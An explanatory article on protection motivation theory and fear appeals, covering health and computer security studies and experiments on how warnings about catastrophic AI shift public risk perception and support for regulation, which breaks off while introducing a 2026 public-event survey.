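# Protection motivation theory and public responses to warnings about AI

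## What is protection motivation theory?

Protection motivation theory (PMT) is a psychological theory about when people act on a warning. The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed it in 1975 and revised it in 1983. It holds that people protect themselves when they judge a threat to be serious and likely to affect them, and believe that a response would work and that they can carry it out. Rogers developed the theory for health, where researchers have tested it most. Researchers have since applied it to tourism, marketing, environmental research and, heavily, computer security. Few studies of warnings about artificial intelligence set out to test PMT, but many of these warnings take the form Rogers had in mind, describing a danger and sometimes a way to respond to it.

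Psychologists call a message of that form a fear appeal. By the early 1970s they had been running experiments on fear appeals for two decades, with conflicting results. In some experiments, frightening people helped. The psychologist Irving Janis argued that fear helps only up to a threshold, beyond which it hinders. Rogers thought earlier researchers had tested too many things at once. A film about lung cancer can show how terrible the disease is, how many smokers get it, and how much quitting would help. If the film changes viewers' minds, researchers can't tell which of these parts changed them.

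In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*, Rogers (1975) split a fear appeal into how bad the event is, how probable it is, and how well the protective response works. Each part prompts a matching judgement in the reader: perceived severity, perceived vulnerability (how likely the harm is to happen to them) and response efficacy (whether the recommended action would reduce the danger). According to the theory, these judgements change people's attitudes, rather than fear itself. The judgements produce protection motivation, which researchers usually measure by asking people what they intend to do.

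### From one product to two sums

In the 1975 version the three judgements multiply:

*Protection motivation = perceived severity × perceived vulnerability × response efficacy*

Rogers took the multiplication from expectancy-value theories, in which motivation depends on how much an outcome matters to someone and how likely their action is to bring it about. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so a patient who thinks a disease is dreadful and certain, but that the treatment is useless, has no motivation to take the treatment.

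The 1983 revision added three things. One was self-efficacy, the belief that one is able to carry out the recommended action, which other psychologists had found to go closely with changes in behaviour. The others were the rewards of carrying on as before (for a smoker, the pleasure of the next cigarette) and the response cost (withdrawal). Rogers grouped all the judgements under two headings and let them add up within each:

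*Threat appraisal = perceived severity + perceived vulnerability − rewards of carrying on*

*Coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response cost*

Protection motivation rises with both totals. A practical advantage of the change, according to Newcastle University's guide to the theory, is that researchers can estimate the effect of each belief separately. Many researchers also drop the rewards term and use the other five beliefs.

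Suppose a student is deciding whether to back up her laptop, and each of her beliefs has an invented score from 0 to 1. She thinks losing her files would be very bad (severity 0.9) and has about an even chance of happening (vulnerability 0.5). Not backing up has a small reward (0.2). She finds backing up easy (self-efficacy 0.9) but slightly tedious (response cost 0.3). At first she trusts the backup drive (response efficacy 0.8). Then she learns that it is faulty and can't restore any files (response efficacy 0).

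| | Drive works | Drive is useless |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 version | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| 1983 threat appraisal | 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1983 coping appraisal | 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.4 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |
| 1983 appraisals added together | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The two versions use different scales, so only the change from left to right is meaningful. Under the 1975 rule, the student's motivation falls to zero. Under the 1983 rule, it drops by about a third, and multiplying the two appraisals instead of adding them would still leave it well above zero (1.68 falling to 0.72). The 1983 result is odd if taken literally, since the student stays fairly keen to copy files onto a drive she knows is dead, partly because copying is easy.

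Still, Rogers (1985) reported evidence for addition in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*. Rogers gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger, varying its severity, its probability and the effectiveness of the response, and asked what they would do. Intentions rose with each of the three, and the pattern fitted a sum, not a product. Few people in such a study are likely to think a response completely useless, so the case where adding gives an odd result may seldom arise. Rogers also cautioned against extending the result too far, because people reason quite logically about an imagined danger but less so about a real one.

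In a better-known experiment, *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) had 153 undergraduates who smoked read made-up educational essays. The essays varied the probability that smoking would harm the reader, the seriousness of the harm, the effectiveness of quitting in reducing the risk, and the reader's ability to control their smoking (self-efficacy). Readers reported stronger intentions to quit when the essay presented the harm as more probable and quitting as more effective. Self-efficacy also raised intentions, which justified its place in the revised theory. Seriousness does not appear among the main effects that Maddux and Rogers list, perhaps because most smokers already know that the diseases are serious.

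Self-efficacy also interacted with probability and with the effectiveness of quitting, so how much a reader's confidence mattered depended on what else the essay claimed. Maddux and Rogers took these interactions as a sign that people frightened by a message make decisions in two ways, which they called "precaution" and "hyperdefensiveness". The interaction with probability links a threat factor to a coping factor, and a model that only adds the factors together cannot produce it. The experiment measured only what smokers intended to do after reading an essay, so it does not show whether they gave up cigarettes.

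### Where fear comes in

Rogers gave fear a minor role in PMT. In the fuller statements of the theory, severity and vulnerability affect motivation partly through fear, and many studies leave fear out. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, thought this left the failures of fear appeals unexplained. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) proposed the extended parallel process model (EPPM), in which beliefs about threat and efficacy lead people to accept a message, while fear leads them to reject it.

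*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes a process in which a reader first judges the threat. If it looks trivial or irrelevant, the reader stops there. If it looks serious, the reader becomes afraid and asks whether anything can be done, weighing efficacy (response efficacy and self-efficacy) against threat. While efficacy outweighs threat, people try to reduce the danger, for example by putting on sunscreen. Once threat outweighs efficacy, they try to reduce their fear instead, by refusing to think about skin cancer, deciding that the risk is exaggerated, or resenting the message as manipulation. PMT researchers call such reactions maladaptive responses because they may ease the fear without reducing the danger.

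Witte calls the crossover the critical point. People with strong efficacy beliefs never reach it, so a bigger threat makes them do more to protect themselves. People with very weak efficacy beliefs reach it immediately. For people in between, a rising threat encourages protective action up to the critical point, then suddenly discourages it. When a message includes nothing about efficacy, readers rely on what they already believed about it, which is important for interpreting the evidence below.

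The two theories therefore make different predictions about the student with the dead drive. Under PMT, she has less motivation to back up, or none. Under the EPPM, she also has a second motivation that works against backing up, so she stops opening emails about disk failure and wants to hear less as they become more alarming.

Witte applied the model to public hazards as well as personal ones. She thought that nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, all dreaded and poorly understood, combined high perceived threat with low perceived efficacy. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities assured people that their own reactors were safe. But a poll near two French nuclear plants found that only 11% wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened. Radon gas in houses was the opposite case. In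 1988 US agencies announced that about 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and the remedy fairly easy, but hardly anyone responded because so few felt threatened.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. Witte counts angry protest by a reactor's neighbours as a way of controlling fear, which looks doubtful. The neighbours cannot move the reactor, so protest may be their most direct way of controlling the danger.

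### Do strong fear messages backfire?

One way to test the EPPM's prediction is to check whether a message that raises perceived threat while efficacy stays low leaves people less willing to act than a milder message or none. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, provide evidence on this. Most report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

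In 2000, Floyd, Prentice-Dunn and Rogers pooled studies of PMT, many of them on cancer prevention, diet, exercise and smoking. They found that self-efficacy was the belief most closely tied to protection motivation. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) list that study among several earlier meta-analyses with positive average effects, ranging from *d* = 0.08 to 0.52.

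Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, came closest to confirming the EPPM. Strong fear combined with high-efficacy messages produced the most behaviour change, and strong fear with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Statements that the recommended action works were associated with effects of *d* = 0.34 for intentions and 0.26 for behaviour, and statements that the reader can carry it out with effects of 0.35 and 0.25. A person can resent a leaflet and still become slightly more inclined to follow it, so the defensive responses don't show that the messages backfired. Bigsby and Albarracín caution that the final comparison of threat with efficacy used an ordinary analysis of variance rather than one designed for pooled studies.

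*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the most direct test, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by *d* = 0.29 on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy. Messages without one still worked, but the effect was roughly half as large, at 0.21 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.29). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average. They also compared high with moderate fear in the 21 samples that allowed it, and found a difference of −0.05 (interval −0.34 to 0.24). This suggests that raising fear past a moderate level makes no difference, though 21 samples leave room for a modest effect either way.

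These samples varied widely, which the averages can hide. Some experiments closely match the EPPM's predictions. In a small experiment on bulimia by Smalec and Klingle, the frightening message had an effect of −0.60 with low efficacy and 1.40 with high efficacy. Wong and Cappella, with more than 270 people in each comparison, found effects of −0.01 and 0.81. Other experiments don't match the predictions at all. In Wurtele and Maddux's exercise study, the message with no efficacy statement had the largest effect (1.42).

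A more serious objection to treating the matter as closed is that a message without an efficacy statement does not necessarily leave its readers feeling helpless. Most people already know that quitting smoking lowers the risk of cancer, and by Witte's own account they will draw on that knowledge. A fairer test needs messages that actively tell people the response is useless or beyond them. Bigsby and Albarracín coded for such messages in 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, where the overall effect was 0.31. Fear appeals that cast doubt on the response were still more effective than the comparison messages (0.23, from 17 comparisons), as were those that cast doubt on both the response and the reader's ability (0.17, from eight). Those that only called the action difficult had an effect of 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of these effects was negative, but the case that matters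 most to the EPPM is among the least studied, with few comparisons available, partly because researchers regard it as unethical to frighten people and then persuade them that nothing will help.

Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues reject the favourable reading. In *Sixty Years of Fear Appeal Research* (2014), they reviewed six meta-analyses and argued against threatening health messages, saying that information about coping, especially about self-efficacy, does more to promote protective action. Part of the disagreement is over which outcomes to count. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) looked only at behaviour and found a statistically non-significant average effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons. The larger meta-analyses pool behaviour with attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. Even in the data of Tannenbaum and colleagues, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger had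 no clear effect on behaviour (interval −0.08 to 0.42), whereas messages that stressed both severity and the reader's own risk did (0.24 to 0.63), as PMT would predict.

The newest of these meta-analyses fits the theory less well on self-efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals worked better when they said the response was effective (0.35, against 0.18 when they didn't), but that telling readers they were able to carry it out did not help (0.29 with this assurance, 0.31 without). In 2014, Sheeran and colleagues had reported that interventions that raised both beliefs did far better than those that raised neither (0.98), and that raising response efficacy alone had a smaller effect (0.38). The two results may be compatible, because Sheeran's team studied interventions that had actually changed people's beliefs, while Bigsby and Albarracín studied what messages said. Telling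 people "You can do it" may not convince anybody. The question is still fairly open, since only one of the 84 manuscripts in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis had varied self-efficacy information independently of response efficacy.

Almost all of these experiments compare different groups of people. Bigsby and Albarracín point to newer studies that follow the same person as fear rises and falls. In those studies, the relation between fear and persuasion is curved, somewhat as Janis had supposed. A strong message could therefore put off some readers and still be more persuasive on average than a weak one.

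The effect of fear appeals also varied by subject. About 80% of the messages in the 2022 meta-analysis concerned health, where the person who acts is usually the person who benefits. The effect was 0.55 for messages about cancer and 0.52 for those about vaccines, weight and other diseases. It was 0.06 for the 11 comparisons on the environment or society, where one reader's action can do little about the danger.

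## Does the theory explain how people respond to computer security threats?

Computer security looks like a good place to test PMT because the dangers are real and users can often protect themselves without help, by installing anti-spyware software, choosing a stronger password or backing up a hard drive. Researchers can sometimes check whether users took these steps rather than relying on what they report. PMT predicts users' intentions fairly well, but it is much less accurate at predicting their behavior.

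Security specialists also found the theory's reasoning familiar, because standards such as the ISO 27000 series tell organisations to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. PMT describes individuals as thinking in much the same way. Sommestad, Karlzén and Hallberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Studies on Protection Motivation Theory and Information Security Behaviour*, call such a person *homo securitas*, after the rational *homo economicus* of economics.

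Malware differs from cancer in some ways, though. In *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Systems Security Research*, Haag, Siponen and Liu (2021) reviewed 67 papers from 2005 to 2017 and pointed out that security threats are invisible and often unfamiliar. A successful attack may leave no trace, so people who run antivirus software for a year may see no sign that it helped. They then have to judge response efficacy by how much they trust the software. Users can also avoid many of the dangers by staying offline. In a study by Chen and Zahedi, people who saw more danger online were more likely to ask for help, but also more likely to cut back on using the internet, especially for sensitive tasks. PMT researchers tend to class avoidance as maladaptive, although giving up online banking does protect against some kinds of fraud.

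### Spyware, backups and a simulated virus

*Fear Appeals and Information Security Behaviors* (Johnston and Warkentin, 2010) tested a fear appeal that warned about spyware (software that secretly collects information from a computer) and recommended anti-spyware software. Users rated statements about the threat, the software and their intentions on a scale from 1 to 5. The message affected their intentions, but the size of the effect depended on how severe they thought the threat was, whether they trusted the software, whether they felt able to use it, and whether people who matter to them would want them to use it. This last factor, social influence, is not one of PMT's beliefs.

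Johnston and Warkentin also found that people who saw a greater threat had less confidence in the software and in themselves. If so, warnings that make the danger look worse could weaken the beliefs that lead people to act. But Wall and Buche (2017), in *To Fear or Not to Fear?*, note that other studies found the opposite relation between threat and confidence.

Five years later, Boss, Galletta and colleagues (2015), in *What Do Systems Users Have to Fear?*, criticised how security researchers had used PMT. By their count, earlier studies had left out parts of the theory, only one had used fear appeals, almost none had measured fear, and none had measured actual behaviour. They ran two studies to show how to do better. The first followed users over time to see whether they backed up their data. In the second, students working at a computer received a virus alert with either a strong or a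 weak fear appeal. The alert material included a warning that the hard drive would become unusable after the next restart and an offer of a program that would remove the malware with 95% certainty. The virus and the program were simulated, and the researchers recorded who used the program.

Boss and colleagues concluded that their fuller model fitted the data better than the models in earlier studies. In their backup study, however, users' intentions to back up their data were a weak guide to whether they did so. According to another abstract of the article, *What Do Users Have to Fear?*, PMT explained 36% of the variation in intentions, but intentions alone explained only 13% of the variation in backups. Adding fear appeals and past experience of losing data raised this to 20%.

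The virus study has a different weakness. Siponen, Rönkkö and colleagues (2024), in *Protection Motivation Theory in Information Security Behavior Research*, rechecked the published averages and found that almost the same share of students used the program in each group, 40% and 38% (p = 0.74). They could not work out how Boss and colleagues got a highly significant result from the same numbers. With only 272 students, the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Still, a model can fit the correlations between beliefs, intentions and behaviour very well even when the message it was meant to explain had no effect.

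### Which beliefs matter most?

None of the 67 papers that Haag and colleagues reviewed tested the whole theory. Most measured the same four beliefs and left out much of the rest:

| Part of the theory | Share of papers that examined it |
|---|---|
| Self-efficacy | 91.0% |
| Perceived severity | 89.6% |
| Perceived vulnerability | 88.1% |
| Response efficacy | 83.6% |
| Response cost | 53.7% |
| Fear | 20.9% |
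| Intrinsic rewards of carrying on as before | 9.0% |
| Maladaptive responses | 6.0% |

Two large meta-analyses found that coping appraisal matters more than threat appraisal. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) pooled 92 studies. Severity, response efficacy and self-efficacy predicted intentions, the evidence on vulnerability was mixed, and response cost made no difference. The two efficacy beliefs had the largest average effects on security behaviour. *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) covered 383 studies and also found that efficacy predicted protection motivation better than threat did.

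The result on response cost is surprising, since people often complain about passwords and updates. Lowry and colleagues attribute it to the way researchers measure cost. They also found that the rewards of carrying on as before, such as the time saved by skipping a precaution, strongly reduced protection motivation and made defensive reactions more likely. Most researchers leave these rewards out of PMT, but they may be one of the more useful parts of the theory.

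Lowry and colleagues give fear a bigger role than Rogers did, reporting that it mattered more than perceived threat. Lowry and Moody also co-wrote the 2015 paper that urged researchers to measure fear. Siponen and colleagues dispute that advice, partly because fear is minor in Rogers's theory. They also doubt that the 2015 questionnaire measured fear at all. One of its items was "My computer might become slower due to malware", which sounds more like a judgement of vulnerability. In a brain-imaging study by Warkentin and colleagues, security warnings did not activate the regions associated with fear. If other researchers use similar questions, some of what the meta-analysis counts as fear may be worry or threat appraisal.

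The same dispute extends to which version of PMT is correct. Boss and colleagues wanted researchers to establish the full theory before adding to it or cutting it down, and referred to a third and latest version. Siponen and colleagues reply that only two versions exist, and that Rogers himself often tested only parts of the theory. None of the 40 recent health studies they examined used every part. They argue that scientists routinely isolate one part of a complicated process, and see no reason to forbid this in PMT research.

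This is a fair defence of experiments, where researchers can vary one belief and leave the others to chance. It works less well for surveys, because beliefs tend to be correlated and leaving one out can distort the estimates for the others. Including them all does not guarantee consistent results. Wall and Buche describe studies in which response efficacy was one of the strongest influences on intentions, one in which it had no significant effect, and one in which it had a weak negative correlation, possibly because severity and self-efficacy were masking its true effect. Self-efficacy can also make protection seem less necessary. In a study of an email authentication service, some people were so confident of spotting bad emails themselves that they saw less need for the tool.

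### When the threat is to the employer

Rogers developed PMT for dangers to the person who receives the warning. But an employee whose stolen password exposes a company's customer records may lose nothing. Haag and colleagues report that employees often feel little concern about security threats at work, while PMT assumes that people need a minimum level of concern before they begin to consider how to respond.

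The evidence partly supports this objection. Sommestad and colleagues pooled 28 surveys and found that correlations with threat appraisal were 0.08 higher on average when the threat was to the individual than when it was to the employer or someone else. Correlations were also 0.05 higher for specific precautions than for general ones like "behaving securely", and 0.03 higher for voluntary behaviour than for mandatory behaviour. These differences are modest. With a correlation of 0.38 instead of 0.30, for example, the belief accounts for 14% of the variation in intentions instead of 9%. Mou and colleagues likewise found that the relationships in PMT were generally stronger in personal settings than at work.

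PMT worked better than a theory designed for the workplace in a study of people working from home. The study, which the researcher Robert Crossler describes in Washington State University's *Fear can inspire remote workers to protect IT resources* (2023), combined PMT with stewardship theory, according to which employees look after their organisation's interests as if they were their own. Crossler thinks stewardship theory still helps to explain why employees break security rules.

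One reply to the objection is that PMT was never meant to explain only self-protection. Rogers and Prentice-Dunn extended it to threats to other people and even other species. In 1981 Shelton and Rogers proposed that empathy is a second route to action when someone else is in danger, but Haag and colleagues found no security study that had tested this. Anderson and Agarwal came close to the related question of whether one person's effort matters to a shared problem. They asked home users whether securing their own computers could help secure the internet, and found PMT relevant to people's intentions to protect both the internet and their own computers.

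Mou and colleagues found that intentions led to behaviour most reliably in workplace and compliance settings. This may be because employers can remind people, set deadlines and check whether they have acted.

### Which messages change behaviour?

Fear appeals may do poorly in workplaces because employers write vague ones. Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues (2020) tested this in three experiments in *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security*. They drew on construal-level theory, which holds that people picture nearby events in detail and distant ones in outline. To use invented examples, "Malware can damage your data" is an abstract warning, and "Opening this attachment will lock your photos until you pay $500" is a concrete one. Concrete appeals produced stronger responses and increased actual compliance as well as intentions.

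Schuetz and colleagues also ran the same experiment with personal and organisational users, and were surprised to find that the organisational users reported more fear and protection motivation. This is compatible with the findings of Mou and colleagues, who measured how closely beliefs and intentions are related, not how high they are. Employees could be more motivated on average even if their beliefs about the threat are worse at predicting which of them will act.

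Experiencing a threat can persuade people more than a description of it. In an experiment by Vance and colleagues, people became more concerned and ignored fewer security warnings after a simulated hacker screen appeared on their computer. The researchers' measure of risk perception only became a strong predictor of who would ignore a warning after this scare.

A field experiment produced the most striking change in behaviour. Virginia Tech's *Study: Interactive security prompts help promote more secure behavior online* (2023) describes how researchers randomly assigned people registering on Socwall.com, a real website, to one of four treatments as they chose a password. People who saw a fear appeal that responded to their password as they typed chose passwords 39 times stronger than those who saw a fixed fear appeal. An ordinary password strength meter did not help. In focus groups with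 40 students, most said the real-time feedback motivated them more than anything else. Because the feedback arrived while people were choosing, they had no time to form a good intention and then forget it. That is encouraging for designers, but it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the threat and how much from the timing.

*Scaring People is Not Enough*, another experiment on passwords, tested the two parts of a fear appeal. Participants received only a frightening message, only information about what to do and how well it works, both, or neither. The combination was the most effective, as PMT predicts.

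A recent experiment was much less encouraging. Meissner, Wilke and Puikytė (2025), in *Can young people be persuaded to adopt secure behavior in cyberspace?*, showed 1,193 Germans aged 14 to 21 text or video in the style of Instagram posts. Some saw a warning about identity theft, and others saw the warning plus information about password managers that addressed some or all of the coping beliefs. A control group saw neutral material about digitalisation. Intentions to take precautions averaged 5.63 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 60 people, or 5%, clicked on a link to a free password manager, and the messages had no detectable effect on clicks.

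The experiment's PMT-based messages had no measurable effect, but participants' beliefs still predicted their intentions. Each extra point of self-efficacy on the seven-point scale was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of a strong intention. Each extra point of response efficacy was associated with 1.45 times the odds, and each extra point of response cost with about 40% lower odds. If the same young people had only been surveyed, the results would have looked like good evidence for PMT.

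Several explanations are possible. The control group already had strong intentions, which left little room for improvement, and Meissner and colleagues think that a single exposure to rather educational posts was too weak. The clicks may also understate how careful the participants were. In an earlier study, 1,402 of 1,800 students ignored a made-up threat and did not install the anti-malware program that came with it. Haag and colleagues suggest that people may have good reasons to refuse such offers, since phishing messages also combine a warning with a request to click on something.

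### Surveys, intentions and ethics

Most of the evidence for PMT in security comes from studies much weaker than these experiments. In the review by Haag and colleagues, 76.1% of the papers relied on a survey at a single point in time, while 10.4% used laboratory experiments and 3.0% used field experiments. A one-off survey can't show whether a belief led to a precaution or the precaution led to the belief. Someone who installs antivirus software may feel less vulnerable as a result, so a survey would link better protection with lower perceived vulnerability. This could help explain why five of the papers found that people who felt more vulnerable were less motivated to protect themselves, the reverse of what PMT predicts.

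Researchers also need respondents to understand the questions as intended. Little was known about whether they do, so *What goes around comes around* used interviews to study how people interpret questionnaire items from PMT and the theory of planned behaviour.

Siponen and colleagues defend measuring intentions because PMT is a theory of motivation, and Rogers himself wrote that intentions are the best measure of protection motivation. They treat whether motivated people then act as a separate question, for which they recommend other theories, such as the health action process approach. They add that studies of future or criminal behaviour may only be able to measure intentions. On this defence, the backup study does not refute PMT, but the theory is less useful to a security manager, who needs people to actually make backups.

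Wall and Buche object on ethical grounds that researchers usually treat fear appeals as a way to control employees and give more thought to the employer's interests than to those of the people being frightened. A message that presents one danger and one correct response also leaves employees little room to ask whether the rule makes sense. They cite evidence that security controls such as monitoring and sanctions can cause stress and resentment, and that some employees react in ways that damage security. That evidence mostly concerns controls harsher than a warning, and if the brain-imaging result is right, an ordinary security warning may not frighten people much. To reduce the problem, Wall and Buche suggest finding out which beliefs do most to persuade people and writing messages that depend less on fear.

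## What do warnings about catastrophic AI do to beliefs and policy support?

Warnings about catastrophic AI usually make people think the danger is greater, at least when they are surveyed a few minutes later. The warnings also seem to increase support for regulating AI or pausing its development, though fewer researchers have reported on this. Researchers know almost nothing about how long either effect lasts.

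Most of these researchers wanted to know how to inform or persuade the public. PMT fits their subject less well than it fits spyware, which a person can guard against by installing a program. One person can do little about existential risk from AI (the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe), so researchers tend to ask about responses that only governments or companies could carry out.

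### Fearful, hopeful and mixed articles

The study closest to a classic fear-appeal experiment is Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Readers then reported the emotions they had felt and answered questions about risk and policy.

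The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of the fearful article's readers chose 7, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. Participants also estimated how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years, and every measure of existential risk showed the same pattern.

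Roniger then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three groups that read an article were more supportive than the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but it did not differ significantly among the three groups, so the experiment does not show that hope works better than fear here.

The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Women and older people were also more likely to support a pause. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles intended somewhat more strongly than the control group to look for more information about the risks and to start a conversation about them in the next six months.

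Roniger used mediation analysis to find out why the articles had these effects. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. As an invented example, suppose the fearful article leaves readers 2 points more afraid than the hopeful one, and each point of fear goes with a risk rating 0.4 points higher. Fear then adds 0.8 to the rating. If readers also find the fearful article 1 point less credible, and each point of credibility goes with a rating 0.3 points higher, the lost credibility subtracts 0.3, for a net difference of 0.5.

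The fearful article frightened people more, which raised their ratings of perceived risk, but they believed it less, which held those ratings down. Fear also went with more support for the regulator. But readers of the hopeful article thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, which explained at least part of their high average support. Fear increased support for the pause, and hope reduced it.

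PMT offers a possible explanation for the difference between the two policies, though Roniger did not test it. Response efficacy is a belief about a particular response, so news that people are already making progress on AI safety could make regulation look workable and an emergency stop look unnecessary.

The fearful article described a danger but said little about what would reduce it. According to the EPPM, such a message should lead people to manage their fear instead of the danger, but the article's readers became more supportive of both policies. Their lower trust in the article might be a mild defensive reaction or a fair judgement that it was one-sided. The survey may also have made this a weaker test of the EPPM, because by asking about a regulator, Roniger gave readers a possible response to the danger just as they were deciding what to think.

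The mediation results are the weakest part of the study, because Roniger randomised the articles but not the fear, credibility or confidence in regulation that they produced. Someone who trusts the government may both expect regulation to work and want more of it, without the expectation causing the desire. The study also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have affected the results. Roniger wrote all three to keep them comparable, but acknowledged that they certainly differed in more than tone.

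The hopeful article also changed both the mood and the evidence that the risk can be reduced. Separating their effects would take at least four articles, with grim and cheerful versions, each written with and without evidence that regulation works.

Roniger acknowledged other problems and called the work highly imperfect. She said she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and had struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. The rise in perceived risk, which appeared on every existential-risk measure, is much more reliable than the explanations for it.

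### Do extinction headlines distract from other harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, preregistering their hypotheses before collecting the data.

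Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

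The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings. A dash means that there is no figure for that study.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
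| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After adjustment for the number of tests, only the two effects on existential harm and the first on immediate harm are statistically significant. The headlines raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the third study also used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points and no longer significant after adjustment. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger third study.

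Participants thought existential harms were less likely than immediate ones to occur within the next ten years, but rated the impact of the two about equally. In PMT's account of threat appraisal, this means perceived vulnerability was lower for existential harms but perceived severity was not higher. The severity ratings are odd, since extinction would be far worse than biased software. Perhaps people find it hard to rate the impact of an outcome they don't quite believe in.

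The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that people's answers mixed likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions, but the effects on existential risk reported in the article all come from the capability question. The headlines clearly made AI seem more dangerous, but it is less clear whether they made a catastrophe seem more probable, more serious or both.

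Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second study, about AI policies. Their article omits those results, so it does not show whether the extra concern led to support for action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran a newer randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It did measure willingness to act, and extinction came last among the harms it compared, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026).

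### Asking before and after

The earliest studies of AI extinction warnings had a simpler design. Researchers asked people for their views, showed them a news item and asked again. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce existential threats, did this with 500 American and Dutch adults. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

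A follow-up in April 2023 tested seven news items, each shown to 50 Americans. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* reports that average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale, depending on the item. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to be more effective at bringing AI to mind as a cause of extinction, which fits Roniger's finding about credibility.

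Support for a pause also rose. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who wanted AI laboratories to stop training models more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. The share who wanted the government to impose a pause if the laboratories did not went from 22% to 35%. But several of the items argued for this policy, including a CNN interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must pause and a *Time* essay that called for shutting AI development down. Participants might have been responding to the danger, the recommendation or the standing of the people who made it.

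None of these surveys had a control group. People who answer a question, watch an alarming video and then see the same question again can easily guess how the researchers expect their answer to change. Some people will also give a different number the second time for no particular reason.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports an informal poll by AI Impacts. People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument about the risk and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by only about 1.3%.

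One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It had the same introduction about a threat to humanity as the others, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling. It was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk, though AI Impacts thought its results looked much like those of the real arguments. The argument that did worst at raising estimates was an appeal to expert opinion, which gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts put on extinction. Participants' average estimate was 24% before they read any arguments, so the 5% figure may have reassured some of them, as one reader of the results suggested.

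Counterarguments made a bigger difference. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. The rounds were small and casual, but they suggest that a warning may raise people's estimates less in a public debate, where they also hear replies, than in a survey that presents the warning alone.

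An event at Harvard University in March 2026 had a different result. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

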